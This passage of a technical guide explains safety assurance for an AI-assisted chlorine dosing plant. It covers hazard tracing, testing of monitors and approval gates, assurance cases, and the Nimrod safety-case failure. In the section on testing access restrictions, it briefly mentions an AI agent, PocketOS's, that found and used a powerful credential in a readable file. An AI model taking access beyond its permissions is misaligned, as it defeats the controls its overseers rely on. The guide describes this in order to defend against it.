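Engineers use tracing to connect each hazard to the tests that show it is under control. JS-SSA describes a closed loop, which for requirement 7 would look like this:

1. The hazard record describes an overdose that starts when an operator approves a harmful proposal.
2. Requirement 7 sets the level and time at which the fallback dose must start.
3. The design assigns this job to a monitor with its own sensor.
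4. One function in the monitor's code compares the reading with 3.25.
5. A test feeds that function rising readings and times the switch.
6. The result goes back into the hazard record, with the version of the code that the staff tested.

Engineers need to follow these links in both directions, forward from the hazards to find any that have no test, and backward from the code to find any that serves no requirement. Knight Capital's Power Peg function was still on its servers nine years after the firm stopped using it, and a backward trace should have exposed it. JS-SSA's code analysis includes a check for unused code, but the guide requires that analysis only at the strictest level of rigour.

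JS-SSA also calls for engineers to tag requirements that create danger, such as "Issue Fire Command", along with those that reduce it. At the water plant, "set the pump to the approved dose" belongs with the requirements that create danger, though an engineer looking only for safeguards might leave it out.

A complete trace shows that every hazard has a test but doesn't show that the tests are good. A reading of 10 would make the monitor switch whether its limit was 3.25 or 9, so a test that used only that reading wouldn't reveal a wrong limit. NASA suggests tracking how many of the hazards that involve software have been tested. A project could reach 100% on that measure with weak tests, so somebody outside the team should read the tests as well as the links.

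NASA's assurance standard, NASA-STD-8739.8B, attaches six tasks to the design rules in SWE-134. The examples on the right apply them to the water plant.

| Assurance task | Example at the water plant |
|---|---|
| Analyse the requirements and design, and help the project implement the rules | Check that the pump starts in a safe state after a restart |
| Assess the source code at every inspection, review and milestone | Check that the gate's code rejects expired approvals |
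| Confirm tests of the data, rules and scripts that affect hazardous behaviour | Test the monitor with the limits in its live settings file |
| Analyse the design for partitioning and isolation | Look for anything the monitor shares with the dosing software |
| Take part in reviews that affect safety-critical software | Join the review of any change to the gate |
| Keep the implementation consistent with the hazard analysis | Recalculate the switching level if the plant buys a bigger pump |

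The task on data is easy to overlook. If somebody typed 32.5 instead of 3.25 into the monitor's settings, the monitor would never act, even if its code were correct. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a program produced data in pound-force seconds instead of newton-seconds.

NASA expects assurance staff to keep "objective evidence" that they did each task, which can be a signature, meeting minutes or a dated email. These records prove that somebody took part but are weak evidence that a control works, so the plant should also keep the raw test results.

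### Testing the controls themselves

For requirement 3, staff can build known-bad proposals from failures in shadow running and from simulated sensor faults. They should set the number of tests in advance, because if they continue until operators catch 29 in a row, almost any group will eventually pass. No misses in 29 tests, one in 46 or two in 61 would each support the tenfold credit.

A strict pass mark will also fail good operators. Operators who miss one harmful proposal in 20 on average have a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. Giving them an 80% chance of passing would take about 200 tests, or nearly four years at one a week. The plant could test more often on a simulator, but operators there know they are being tested.

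To test requirement 4, staff should try the forbidden actions in a copy of the control system that has the same access rights. On the live system, a test command to delete the dose records would delete them if the restriction were missing. The tester first runs each command from an administrator's account to confirm that it works, since a typing error could otherwise look like a refusal. The tester then repeats it with the software's own credentials. Finally, the tester searches every file the software can read for other credentials and tries those too. PocketOS's agent found its powerful token in such a file.

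The link to the reviewer can fail at several moments, so staff should test cutting it before the proposal appears, while the operator is reading it, and after the operator approves but before confirmation comes back. In the first two cases, the fallback dose should start on time. In the third, the pump should apply the approved dose once, and the screen should show the true setting when the link returns.

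Staff should time a stop under the worst conditions they can create. For requirement 7, the simulated reading should cross 3.25 just after the monitor finishes a check, while the dosing computer is overloaded. They should report the slowest run rather than the average. They can't overdose real customers, so they have to calculate how long the chlorine in the pipes would keep rising after the switch. JS-SSA allows analysis where a realistic test is impossible or too expensive.

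*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measures for AI agents, including the rate of unsafe actions, confirmation before actions and how well people can interrupt the agent. The results could support a safety analysis. But a test that only counts how often an agent asks for confirmation measures the agent's behavior, not whether the approval gate would stop an agent that didn't ask.

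Staff also have to decide which tests to repeat after a change. The Department of Defense points out that isolating critical code allows lighter testing of changes to everything else. A new colour scheme for the plant's monthly reports shouldn't require another timed stop, provided the reporting software is isolated from the critical code.

### A small assurance case

An assurance case explains why all these results justify calling the system safe. In the approach that the Department of Defense describes, engineers start with a claim and split it into smaller ones until evidence can support each. They also record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. A small case for the water plant could look like this:

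| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In normal use, harmful doses reach customers no more than once in 100 years |
| Argument | The software makes at most 10 harmful proposals a year, operators miss at most 1 in 10, and the monitor fails to stop at most 1 in 100 of those. If these failures are independent, the rate is 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year |
| Evidence | 125 days of shadow running without a harmful proposal, 29 planted proposals caught in a row, 299 successful timed stops, failure records for the monitor's parts, and the isolation tests |
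| Open doubt | Floodwater might make all the chlorine sensors misread in the same way, so the operator and the monitor would miss the same bad dose |

The open doubt is serious enough to block the claim, because such a shared error would use up the whole tolerable rate if it let one harmful dose in 1,000 past both safeguards. To resolve it, the plant could compare the sensor readings with laboratory results during a flood. Until then, it could limit the claim to ordinary river water and switch the software off when the river rises.

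The evidence has weaknesses too. If staff ran all 299 stops in one week, they would mostly be testing the same healthy monitor and wouldn't learn how often its parts wear out. Even if the tests support each of the three limits with 95% confidence, they guarantee only 85% confidence that all three hold. The Department of Defense lists overall confidence, time and complexity among the difficulties of an assurance case.

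### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

Critics object that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, worked on with the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died.

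Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have revealed the Nimrod's fire risk and prevented the loss. He found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

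Having an independent assessor check the case is a common and sensible safeguard, but it can fail. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod project's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had not done the job properly. An assessor needs enough time, the right to choose tests and the power to block a release. According to IEC (2026), the third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on how independent assurance work must be and more detailed ones on people's competence.

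Another reply is to record the arguments against the claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises *Assurance 2.0*, an approach that calls for engineers to address these arguments, called defeaters, explicitly and to treat evidence in terms of probability. This gives reviewers something specific to challenge, but a team can still list weak objections and dismiss them. The Nimrod's open hazards also show that writing down a doubt achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. At the water plant, somebody outside the software team should propose doubts, and each doubt should have an owner, a deadline and a restriction that applies until the owner resolves it.

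Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and easier to understand, but didn't recommend abandoning them. He proposed calling them "risk cases", a name that at least makes it clear that their authors should look for risks.

### Where older standards don't fit learned software

Engineers can trace a requirement only if they can point to the code that implements it. No line of a neural network's code implements a requirement such as "propose less chlorine when the flow falls". Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications.

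Belliardi (2026), secretary of the IEC committee for industrial automation, lists other difficulties in *IEC TC 65*. A learned system may give different outputs for the same input, so engineers may be unable to reproduce an incident. They also can't patch one part of a model as they would patch ordinary code, and may have to retrain it. At the water plant, a retrained model would have to repeat the 125 days of shadow running.

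Engineers can still write testable requirements about the data and conditions a model must handle. ISO/PAS 8800 takes this approach for AI in road vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that engineers derive the requirements from sources including the range of possible inputs and weaknesses found in operation. The water plant could require a minimum number of floodwater readings in the test data, and add more after any failure in a flood.

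ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in designing safety functions. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. If the dosing software uses AI and the monitor doesn't, the plant is an example of the second use. That arrangement is the easiest to defend because the older methods still work for the monitor.

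The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Belliardi listed all three as unfinished in May 2026, and the safety consultancy Reynolds & Moore (2026) still called the specification a draft in a notice for a webinar on 30 June.

IEC's draft scope for the third edition of IEC 61508 divides AI-related software into technology classes. The standard would cover Class I by itself, and Class II only in combination with TS 22440. It would not cover Class III, which TR 5469 uses for technology that no known set of methods can make acceptable. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. According to IEC (2026), the software part will add requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and a separate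 annex of guidance on data-driven systems.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, relies on a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) announced the current edition, which added trucks. A safety case suits learned software because the developer can argue from several kinds of evidence without tracing every behaviour to a line of code. But UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes the vehicle drives without human supervision. A team using this approach for the water plant would have to add its own argument about the operator, supported by tests such as those using known-bad proposals.
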